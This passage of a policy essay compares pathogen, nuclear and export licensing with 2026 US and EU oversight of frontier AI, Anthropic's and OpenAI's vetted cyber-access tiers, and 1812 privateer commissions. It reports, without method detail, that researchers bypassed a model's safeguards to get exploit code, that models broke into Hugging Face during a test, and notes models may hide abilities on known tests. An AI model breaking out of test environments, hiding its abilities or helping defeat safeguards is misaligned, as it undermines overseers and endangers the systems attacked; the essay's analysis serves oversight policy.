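Such a scheme can fail when it relies on licence holders to report their own accidents. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a listed bacterium, and the university did not report it. The CDC learned of the infection about a year later, after the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, had pressed the university for its records. The CDC suspended all the university's work with listed agents, and the university paid $1 million to settle the matter. The penalties were adequate, but they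 depended on the CDC learning of an infection that the university had a strong incentive not to report.

### Nuclear licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the possession of enriched uranium and plutonium, and it separately licenses the building and running of reactors. Its rules for material are based on weight. A holder of significant quantities must regularly measure its stock and check the result against its records, so a shortfall can reveal a theft that nobody saw. This method would not work for pathogens, because a thief needs only a few cells and can grow the rest, so the Select Agent Program relies more on vetting people and locking rooms than on tracking quantities.

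Reactor licensing also requires more before work begins than the Select Agent Program does. The applicant must show that its design would withstand specified accidents, and the Commission's staff examine the analysis and publish their evaluation. Anyone whose interests the licence may affect can request a hearing. The program gives a laboratory's neighbours no comparable right and does not require applicants to prove that their research is worth the risk.

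Regulators could adopt the hearing and the burden of proof from reactor licensing for an AI licence, but not yet the engineering analysis, because no developer can predict a frontier model's behaviour in adverse conditions as well as an engineer can predict a pressure vessel's. A reactor's design also stays largely the same through a licence of up to 40 years, while a developer may replace a model within months.

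### What fails to carry over to AI models

A thief can steal a model's weights, or trained parameters, by copying a computer file. The original stays in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. A licence should require controls that prevent or detect copying, such as limits on data leaving the servers, logs that staff cannot alter, and approval by two people before anyone handles the weights. The holder should have to report any unexplained transfer without waiting for proof of a loss, which it may never be able to obtain.

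R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export officials can trace physical goods by serial number, check the buildings where buyers store them and visit to see how they are used, but a model offered over the internet has no stock to trace and no site to visit. This objection is strong for customers, whom the holder may know only by an email address and a payment card. It is weaker for the holder, because an inspector can visit the data centre where the weights are kept and test who can access them.

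A licence also has to take effect before the holder publishes the weights. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum on American agencies' existing powers, explains that export rules generally do not cover software that anyone may obtain and pass on. Open models are only months behind the frontier, so licensing possession at a given level of ability may achieve little more than a short delay.

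Timing is also a difficulty, because the pathogen list names organisms that scientists already know to be dangerous, whereas a developer learns what a model can do by testing it after it exists. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such a test. A duty that began only when a test result crossed a threshold would have come too late to impose any conditions on that test. A regulator can instead trigger basic security duties using something the developer knows in advance, such as the amount of computing used in training, and add stricter duties as test results arrive. A computing threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones trained with little computing, so officials also need the power to designate individual models.

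Finally, a developer cannot remove a model's ability to write exploits as cleanly as a laboratory can give up its ricin, because the model uses much the same skill to find and repair bugs. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that one model can serve scientific research, software development and cyber operations at the same time. A regulator can therefore license a model together with its safeguards, requiring strong ones for the public and permitting weaker ones for users the developer has vetted. The licence should name the exact version and lapse if the developer retrains the model or loosens the safeguards. Such a licence protects the public only as well as the safeguards do, and in June 2026 users worldwide lost access to a model because of a dispute over its safeguards.

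### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

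Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory requirement for "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Under section 5(c), the order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a hospital left off the list of early partners could not use the order to demand a reason.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the scheme voluntary in form but stresses what it sets up, including a government-run review before release. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House announced it had met the August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

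Compared with the pathogen rules, the order lacks most features of a licence. Developers do not have to apply, no law makes it a crime to hold a covered model without approval, and the order sets no penalty for developers that do not take part.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5, and on what authority

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a real licence requirement on one company, Anthropic, which had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

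On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

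The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two incompatible accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the vulnerability was grave and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the trick was narrow and exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find.

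Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This report is more specific than anything the government made public, although Anthropic had an interest in the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners so that they could use Mythos. He withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter, that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, dedicated staff, and computing power for testing.

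Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Just Security notes that Commerce has fairly regularly used such private letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

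Lutnick used these powers in new ways. He treated the model itself as a controlled item and remote use of it as an export, and he applied a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to every foreigner. In three earlier advisory opinions, the department had concluded that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

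Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, which is that access might amount to a slow release of the technology because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). But the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer may be able to reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein thinks the department plausibly has authority over the weights and perhaps some dangerous outputs, but doubts that it has authority over all remote use. The letter probably went further than the existing rules allow. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, partly on that ground, but Lutnick's withdrawal a week later made a ruling less likely.

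### Whether the voluntary framework works as a licence

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these events together turned the framework into a licence in practice, though it concedes that no single step did so. Its best evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

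The description is fair for those weeks. A company that had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening could not easily treat a government request as optional. But the Center infers OpenAI's motive from the timing, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to stay on good terms with officials.

Both episodes also took place before the framework was complete. They show that the government could control releases without it, by using export law against one company and making a request to another, but not what the framework has done since August. The claim is therefore well supported for two releases in the summer of 2026 but unproven for the framework, and outsiders cannot settle the question while the framework's terms remain secret. The Center itself accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models,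 with disclosure and judicial review.

### The European Union's powers and the White House accord

The European Union does not license models either, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

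The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests, and tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can respond before the Commission fines it and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. This procedure would have given Anthropic much of what it lacked in June, though the Commission would struggle to act within 90 minutes if a model were helping someone attack a power grid.

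The Act's main gap is in regulating possession. Its duties centre on placing a model on the European market, and its recitals exclude some models that a company uses only internally. A developer that keeps a dangerous model in its own laboratory may therefore have few obligations to the Commission, even though the Hugging Face break-in began during a developer's own test.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, covers models during training. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promises to monitor its models, set up a team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts observes in *Recent Developments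 In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), although Trump called it "morally binding".

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December and minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January. Outsiders can use these dates to check whether the companies have kept their promises, but a company that misses one does not lose permission to possess a dangerous capability, because no permission is required.

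| Instrument | What brings a holder or model under it | Who examines | What officials can do | Route of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agent registration | Holding a listed germ or toxin | CDC or Agriculture Department, with FBI checks on people | Refuse, suspend or revoke; seek fines or prosecution | Written appeal, then the courts |
| June 2026 executive order | The developer's choice to take part | NSA and other agencies | Test the model and help choose early partners | None under the order |
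| Export letter of 12 June | A letter to a named company | Commerce Department | Require a licence; seek penalties for breach | Limited review in court |
| EU AI Act | Computing used in training, or designation | European Commission | Test, restrict, withdraw, recall, fine | Right to be heard, then the EU's courts |
| White House accord | Signature | The company's own team, its auditor and its board | Nothing formal | None |

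### Disputes over licensing

**Capture by incumbents.** Large companies can afford lawyers and test laboratories, and they often help officials write the tests. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety fears to win rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. Exempting smaller companies is one response. A draft bill from Anthropic builds on a framework limited to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Such an exemption works for paperwork about new models but works badly for possession, because a ten-person firm with a stolen copy of Mythos would be as dangerous as a large one. The Select Agent Program rightly requires small laboratories to register too.

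Capture can also happen through the choice of early partners, who can repair their own systems before competitors know what to look for. Amazon, whose report set off the June order, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. No public evidence shows that Amazon acted in bad faith, but officials should ask anyone who reports a licensed model to declare such interests, and should reproduce the finding themselves before acting on it.

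**Free speech.** Critics can argue that a model's answers are information and that requiring permission to provide them is censorship in advance. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel found that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never ruled. The strongest reply is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which another appeals court upheld limits on code that unlocked DVDs because the law targeted what the code did, not what it expressed. That reasoning applies fairly well to a licence that covers control of the weights and the ability to break into computers. It would not justify a licence that let officials object to a model's political answers, and the Center for American Progress fears that officials would make such demands in secret.

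The Export Control Reform Act exempts most actions taken under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Anthropic therefore had no right to advance notice, and a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution. The need to act quickly justifies this exemption when a weapon part is about to leave a port. That justification is much weaker two weeks later, when officials have had time to write down their reasons and a judge has had time to read them.

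The bills before Congress differ on whether the developer or the government must prove its case. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a full licensing system, requiring companies to get authorisation to develop the most advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new department would inspect the models, and some reckless violators could face 20 years in prison. Anthropic's draft would let only the Commerce Department block a model, and only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model could foreseeably, in the near future, cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. That threshold would be hard to meet before an attack had happened. Anthropic wrote the draft after its own suspension. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate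 negotiators are working on another text that would let the government block unsafe models. Democrats won both houses in November, but with a Republican president the fate of any bill is uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

**Regulators' expertise.** One objection to licensing is that an agency that cannot tell a serious bypass from a routine one will either approve everything or overreact. The June episode gives this some support, since the government reportedly approved Fable's release and then acted against it three days later. But governments do employ people who can judge a bypass. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department already had the expertise. A licensing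 law could require the official who signs a suspension to obtain the testers' written assessment first, or within two days in an emergency.

**Informal pressure.** When officials make a request instead of issuing an order, the company has nothing to appeal against and its customers have nobody to sue. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf, but a company that wants good relations with Washington has little reason to bring such a case. Informal requests can, however, be more flexible than orders. GPT-5.6 stayed available to some users and reached a broad launch in about two weeks, while the formal order made Fable unavailable to everyone. Officials could keep most of that flexibility if they put each request in writing, gave it an expiry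 date and published it once the danger had passed.

### Signs of a bad licence

A licensing authority that has never refused anyone may have excellent applicants, or it may be approving every application it receives. A reviewer can tell which by checking whether companies withdrew applications and what changes officials required before approval. If there were no withdrawals and no required changes, the examination is probably a formality.

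Unpublished criteria are a more direct warning. The NSA can reasonably keep its test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to hide its abilities on them. But this doesn't justify keeping secret the level of ability that matters, the grounds for refusal or the time officials have to decide. The Select Agent Program, for example, publishes its list of germs but not instructions for growing them.

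Unequal treatment without written reasons is another sign. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. There may have been a good technical reason, but none is on the public record, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate blacklisting. Lutnick's withdrawal of the restrictions raises the same problem. He referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Without the evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether he changed his mind because of the new filter, the promises of staff and computing power, or the cost of keeping the models offline.

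A reviewer should also check how the authority learns of incidents. If every report on file came from the licence holder, the authority is relying on the holder to report its own failures, as the CDC relied on Texas A&M before the Sunshine Project asked the university for its records. Protected reporting channels for employees and outside researchers would help, as would inspectors who read the access logs themselves.

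Officials can easily test their own consistency by removing the companies' names from the files of several old decisions and asking colleagues who did not work on them to decide the cases again, using only the published criteria. If the colleagues reach very different results, the original decisions probably depended on something that the criteria leave out.

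## Granting access through a developer's own programme

American law does not require a licence to use a model with strong cyber abilities, so in most cases the developer decides who may use one. Anthropic and OpenAI both withhold some abilities from the public and run programmes that offer them to vetted users. The security firm must be admitted to one of these programmes before it can use the strongest models on its client's network.

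### What a grant changes

A grant changes what the developer's servers will do for a particular account. For example, Claude Fable's classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Approved organisations can use Mythos, with fewer requests blocked.

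In Anthropic's programme, a mistaken approval is much more dangerous at the middle level of access than at the lowest. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage attack challenges, with five attempts at each, under the safeguards that different users would face. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the public safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest level of approved access, 4 attempts succeeded and the safeguards interrupted the other 46. At the middle level, the safeguards blocked nothing and 34 attempts succeeded.

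### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

At first, Anthropic chose the users itself. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source systems, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

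In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the nearest thing to a published criterion at that stage. It states that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO, Samsung and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

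On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. Organisations and individuals now apply. The current guide, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the process:

1. The applicant chooses a tier to match its work. Reviewing code and patching known flaws need no approval. Defense Access covers malware analysis and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and writing exploits, and Specialized Access covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids, with their operators' permission.
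2. It proves its identity. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.
3. It describes its security work and, for the two higher tiers, supplies evidence of it.
4. It attests that it has certain security controls. Red Team applicants need sign-in methods that resist phishing, devices under the organisation's control, and background checks on staff.
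5. Anthropic decides. It aims to take two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has slowed the latter. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews every organisation with the US government.
6. The organisation's administrator switches the access on for particular staff, up to 75 people in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier.

Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier without new approval for the models they already used. A new applicant for that tier has to show what work it cannot do with Red Team Access. Many of the April and June members joined to repair their own software, so some of them may now have looser restrictions than their work requires.

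### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By April the participants included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). OpenAI had also given the American and British government testing bodies a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to evaluate.

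The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. In its guide, OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most security teams. Blue reduces refusals of defensive work on several general models, but the Astra models keep their ordinary safeguards. Daybreak Red also reduces refusals on Astra and gives access to models built for cyber work, so that users can run penetration tests and develop exploits. Access to the strongest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

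Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Organisations describe their capabilities, the work they want to do and the workspace they will use. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor concerns usefulness to other people, so a reviewer could cite it in favour of a volunteer whose code is widely used or a large vendor with many customers. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

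An approval covers only the workspace or project it names, and the administrator has to turn the access on. Users may not resell the access, build it into a product or pass it to outsiders, and they may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Security companies that serve customers can join a separate partner programme, which OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes. Accenture, NCC Group and other partners use the models on a customer's behalf without giving the customer direct access.

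### What the programmes disclose

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Detailed evidence for Red Team Access, more general tests for the other tiers | Broad factors, plus account-security rules for individuals |
| Numbers admitted | About 200 Glasswing partners by June; the guide gives no figure for the three tiers | Some participants named; the guide gives no total |
| Refusals | No count in the guide | No count in the guide |
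| Appeals | A new application after seven days; the guide mentions no outside body | Help from support; the guide describes no appeal |
| Removals | At Anthropic's "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies; no count | Individuals had to meet new security rules by 1 October to keep access; no general procedure or count in the guide |

Anthropic was more open about refusals in October than in December. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explained that the company considered an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert the capability or that a government could compel access, and that it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. By early December the guide no longer included this explanation, though Anthropic may still apply the same tests.

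Applying again after seven days helps someone who sent the wrong certificate, but does little for someone whom Anthropic has misjudged, because the same company applies the same judgement. The appeal form that Anthropic offers for banned accounts goes to its own safeguards team.

Some refusals may come from faulty software. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher complained that he had passed the identity check but was still told he might be ineligible. Support staff told him they could not find out what was wrong or escalate the case. Users in another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, reported similar trouble. These accounts are unverified and do not show how common the problem is, but a named person with the power to reopen a file would resolve such a case whatever its cause.

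### Four applications

Suppose that a hospital group, an open-source maintainer, a foreign government agency and the security firm all apply.

**The hospital group** wants to find flaws in its own network. Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure, so the group's line of work is no obstacle. Whether it gets access will probably depend on its security controls. From 15 December Anthropic requires phishing-resistant sign-in even at this tier and no longer allows long-lived access keys. A hospital with old systems and a small IT staff may struggle to meet these requirements. If it can't, it could still scan its code with Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product open to enterprise customers outside the programme, as Help Net Security reports. But a hospital writes little of the software it runs, so these scans will miss most of its exposure.

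Wrongly refusing the group would leave patients at risk from a flaw it might have found. If Anthropic wrongly accepted the group's assurances about security and a criminal took over a staff account, the criminal could choose any victim, though the limits on Defense Access would reduce the damage.

**The open-source maintainer** looks after a small library that thousands of companies use, and has no employer. Both developers accept individuals, but only into the lower tier. Anthropic decides based on identity and a credible description of security work, and a history of reporting flaws helps. The maintainer can check whether a reported flaw is real, but however skilled she is, she cannot get the access meant for developing exploits because she is not an organisation. With OpenAI, she also has to use the Astra models with their ordinary safeguards.

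The rule exists because an organisation has a registration, colleagues who may notice misuse, and assets that a court can seize. But wrongly refusing her would mostly harm the companies that use her library, and they would never learn that she had applied. A wrong admission could harm the same companies, since an impostor who had patiently earned a maintainer's position might pass an identity check under his real name.

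**The foreign agency** defends its country's ministries and sometimes shares what it finds with the national intelligence service. Anthropic admits government teams, so the agency is not excluded for being foreign or public. Under the October criteria, its access would depend on whether the intelligence service could demand the same access and whether the agency worked mainly for that service. OpenAI's factors include "risk considerations", which are broad enough to cover the same questions. If the agency wanted to test its country's power grid in the Specialized tier, the US government would take part in the review.

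Wrongly refusing the agency would harm its country's citizens, who cannot vote out Anthropic's managers or the American officials. If the agency were wrongly admitted, the harm would fall on whomever the intelligence service chose to hack, perhaps journalists or a neighbouring state. Those people have even less chance of being heard, which is a good reason for caution. It is also a good reason to give the agency written grounds for a refusal, so that it could offer a remedy, such as a legal barrier between its defenders and the intelligence service.

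**The security firm** needs Red Team Access. Its application depends on proof of past work, for which Anthropic has unusually precise rules. The firm qualifies for consideration if it has a recognised testing accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, work order or client reference from the past year.

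That approval covers only the firm's own systems. To test its client's network, the firm needs a second approval for a "managed service", in which its staff operate the model and the client sees only finished results. OpenAI permits tests of other people's systems with their explicit consent, but it bars customer-facing use and refers companies that do such work to the partner programme. Before starting a paid test, the firm should get written confirmation of which arrangement covers it.

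If the firm is wrongly refused, it loses contracts to approved competitors, and its clients get a weaker test or pay more for one. This is a particular risk for a new firm, which needs a recent client's report to qualify but may need the access to win a client. Wrongly admitting the firm mainly harms the owners of systems it attacks without permission. Neither programme would cover the firm's second job, disabling the gang's server, unless the developer accepted a state's commission as permission.

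### Keeping access with the people who were approved

Even when a developer vets an applicant correctly, somebody else can still use the account. The early reports of unauthorised access to Mythos came when Anthropic had invited only about 50 partners. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, told SC Media that a larger programme brings more access-control problems and more damage if the controls fail.

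Anthropic enforces some of its conditions technically. For example, its console leaves a Defense workspace inactive if the workspace's access keys last longer than seven days. But under the guide, an organisation only has to attest to its background checks, and self-reporting of this kind failed at Texas A&M. A developer could ask a few members each month for proof of the checks.

Monitoring also has a gap. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company normally keeps data for 30 days to check for misuse. Some customers with an existing exemption can join the programme without this retention until Anthropic can run these checks on data the customer holds. Confidential work may justify the exemption, but the exemption leaves Anthropic with less evidence if it later suspects one of those customers.

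### Whether a company should distribute security

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies wanted it for their products, and infrastructure operators for their defences. Critics object that no public body gave the developers a mandate to decide who gets access.

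The objection is strongest where one party's gain is another's loss. A security vendor with early access can sell a better product than a vendor without it, and criminals looking for an easy target may turn from a bank that has repaired its systems to one that could not. The same applies between countries. Anthropic also has commercial ties to some of the beneficiaries. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners, and customers could reach Mythos Preview through their cloud services. These companies run much of the world's software, so an impartial committee might have chosen them too. But without a published comparison of candidates, outsiders cannot tell how much the business relationship influenced the choice.

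Anthropic's main defence is that a delay lets defenders repair software before attackers get similar tools. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches. A vendor's repairs to a widely used product benefit even customers who have never heard of Glasswing, which is a good argument for giving vendors priority.

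However, the figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and they count flaws found. The company says that verifying and patching flaws are now the bottleneck. Patches can also expose customers who are slow to install them, because an attacker can study a patch to learn what it repaired. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular warned in SC Media that updates might arrive faster than many organisations could install them. The delay probably helped defenders overall, which justifies having a restricted list but does little to settle who should draw it up.

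A second reply is that no public body was ready in April, which is largely true. Government institutes could test a model's abilities, but they had no procedure for choosing its users. Otto reported for CyberScoop that the executive order on voluntary testing came only in June, hours after Anthropic had announced its expansion. The reply weakens with time, and Anthropic seems to accept this. In April it suggested that an independent third-party body might be ideal for such work "in the medium term". By October it was reviewing top-tier applicants with the government, but it still made the other decisions itself.

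Defenders of the programmes can also point out that Anthropic would still have been making a decision with public consequences if it had released the model to everyone or to nobody. Open release would have helped attackers immediately, and withholding the model would have left the flaws in place. But Anthropic could have shared parts of the decision, for example by letting hospital associations nominate hospitals or by asking outsiders to rank the candidates against published criteria.

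Developers can also rely less on the list by distributing results instead of access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a user who receives only a suggested patch has much less opportunity for misuse than one who can direct the model. Developers can therefore serve far more people this way. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced cyber tools, which is too many to review carefully for direct access. The partners who build the products then become gatekeepers themselves, though customers can at least choose among them.

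### Four remedies

Publishing criteria is the easiest improvement. Anthropic's evidence list for testing firms shows that a developer can be specific without helping impostors much, since an accreditation is hard to fake even when everyone knows it counts. Both companies should also publish their grounds for refusal and regular totals of applications, admissions, refusals and removals, broken down by tier, country and type of applicant. Outsiders could then see if, for example, maintainers were refused ten times as often as banks, and ask why.

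An **outside appeal body** would help applicants who meet the criteria but are still refused. Giving it the power to order admission, however, might force a developer to serve a user it had good reason to distrust, perhaps on evidence the developer could not share. A more workable panel would read the file in confidence and could require different staff to make a new decision and give written reasons. It should also hear appeals against removal, with access suspended in the meantime, because losing the tools halfway through a contract harms a testing firm more than never having had them.

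**State approval of the list** was tried in June. Lutnick's partial exemption for Mythos 5 listed in an annex the organisations that could use the model, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 American companies and institutions qualified, but it was unclear which ones (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). An elected government was responsible for this list, which is an advantage over a company's choice. But applicants still had no public criteria, and defenders abroad depended on a government that is not accountable to them. State approval is most defensible for the Specialized tier, where a mistake could shut down a power grid, and the government should give reasons and allow appeals, just as a company should.

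**Reserved places** would protect defenders who have little money or influence, such as rural hospitals, small water companies and volunteer maintainers. Developers already subsidise some of this work. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI has set aside $10 million for its cybersecurity grants. But credits pay for finding flaws, and a volunteer who receives 300 reports still has to check them and repair the flaws in her spare time. A reserved place should therefore include paid help with repairs. An outside body should choose who gets one, because a developer that chose the recipients itself would have the same discretion as before.

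## How states licensed private force: privateers and chartered companies

The security firm needs a commission from a state, as well as access to a model, to disable the gang's server abroad. From the thirteenth century to the nineteenth, states commissioned private ships to attack foreign trade, and England let a trading company raise armies and make war in Asia. Governments tried to control both, but had much more success with the ships.

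### The procedure in 1812

A privateer was a privately owned ship that held a letter of marque, a state document authorising it to capture enemy vessels. In peacetime, a merchant robbed by foreigners could get a letter allowing him to take goods of equal value from any of their countrymen, as Egloff (2015) explains in *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering*. In wartime, governments used privateers to attack enemy trade in general.

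The United States had about 15 warships ready for sea when it went to war with Britain in June 1812. Congress used the declaration of war to authorise the President to issue letters of marque, and eight days later it set the rules for them in *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*.

The owners applied for a commission in writing, describing the ship, its armament and the intended size of the crew, and giving the name and home of every owner. They and the captain then gave a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 if the ship carried more than 150 men, with at least two guarantors who had no stake in the ship. The bond secured their promise to obey American law, treaties and the President's written instructions, to pay for any damage they did by breaking these, and to return the commission if the President revoked it, which he could do at will. The bond was small compared with the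 possible winnings, since a single prize could be worth $150,000. But the guarantors risked their own money without sharing in the profits, so they had good reason to find out whom they were vouching for.

The letter named the ship, its owners and its officers. According to Kert's *‘True, Publick and Notorious’* (2021), it was good for one cruise of three to six months, and a new captain or a change of rigging required a new letter. The captain had to keep a journal of the ships he met, the ports he visited and the prizes he took. When he came home, he swore that it was true and handed it to the customs officers, who counted his men and guns. He could not sail again until they certified that the ship matched its commission. Navy officers could inspect his papers at sea, and American consuls could do so abroad. A captain who falsified his journal risked losing the commission and $1,000, half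 of which went to the informer. Smuggling also forfeited the commission. The navy could court-martial the crew for their offences.

Before selling or even unloading the cargo, the crew had to bring the prize into an American or friendly port and have a court condemn it, that is, rule that they had captured it lawfully. The judge sat without a jury and relied on the ship's papers and the captured sailors' answers to a standard set of questions. Kert found that simple cases took three or four weeks.

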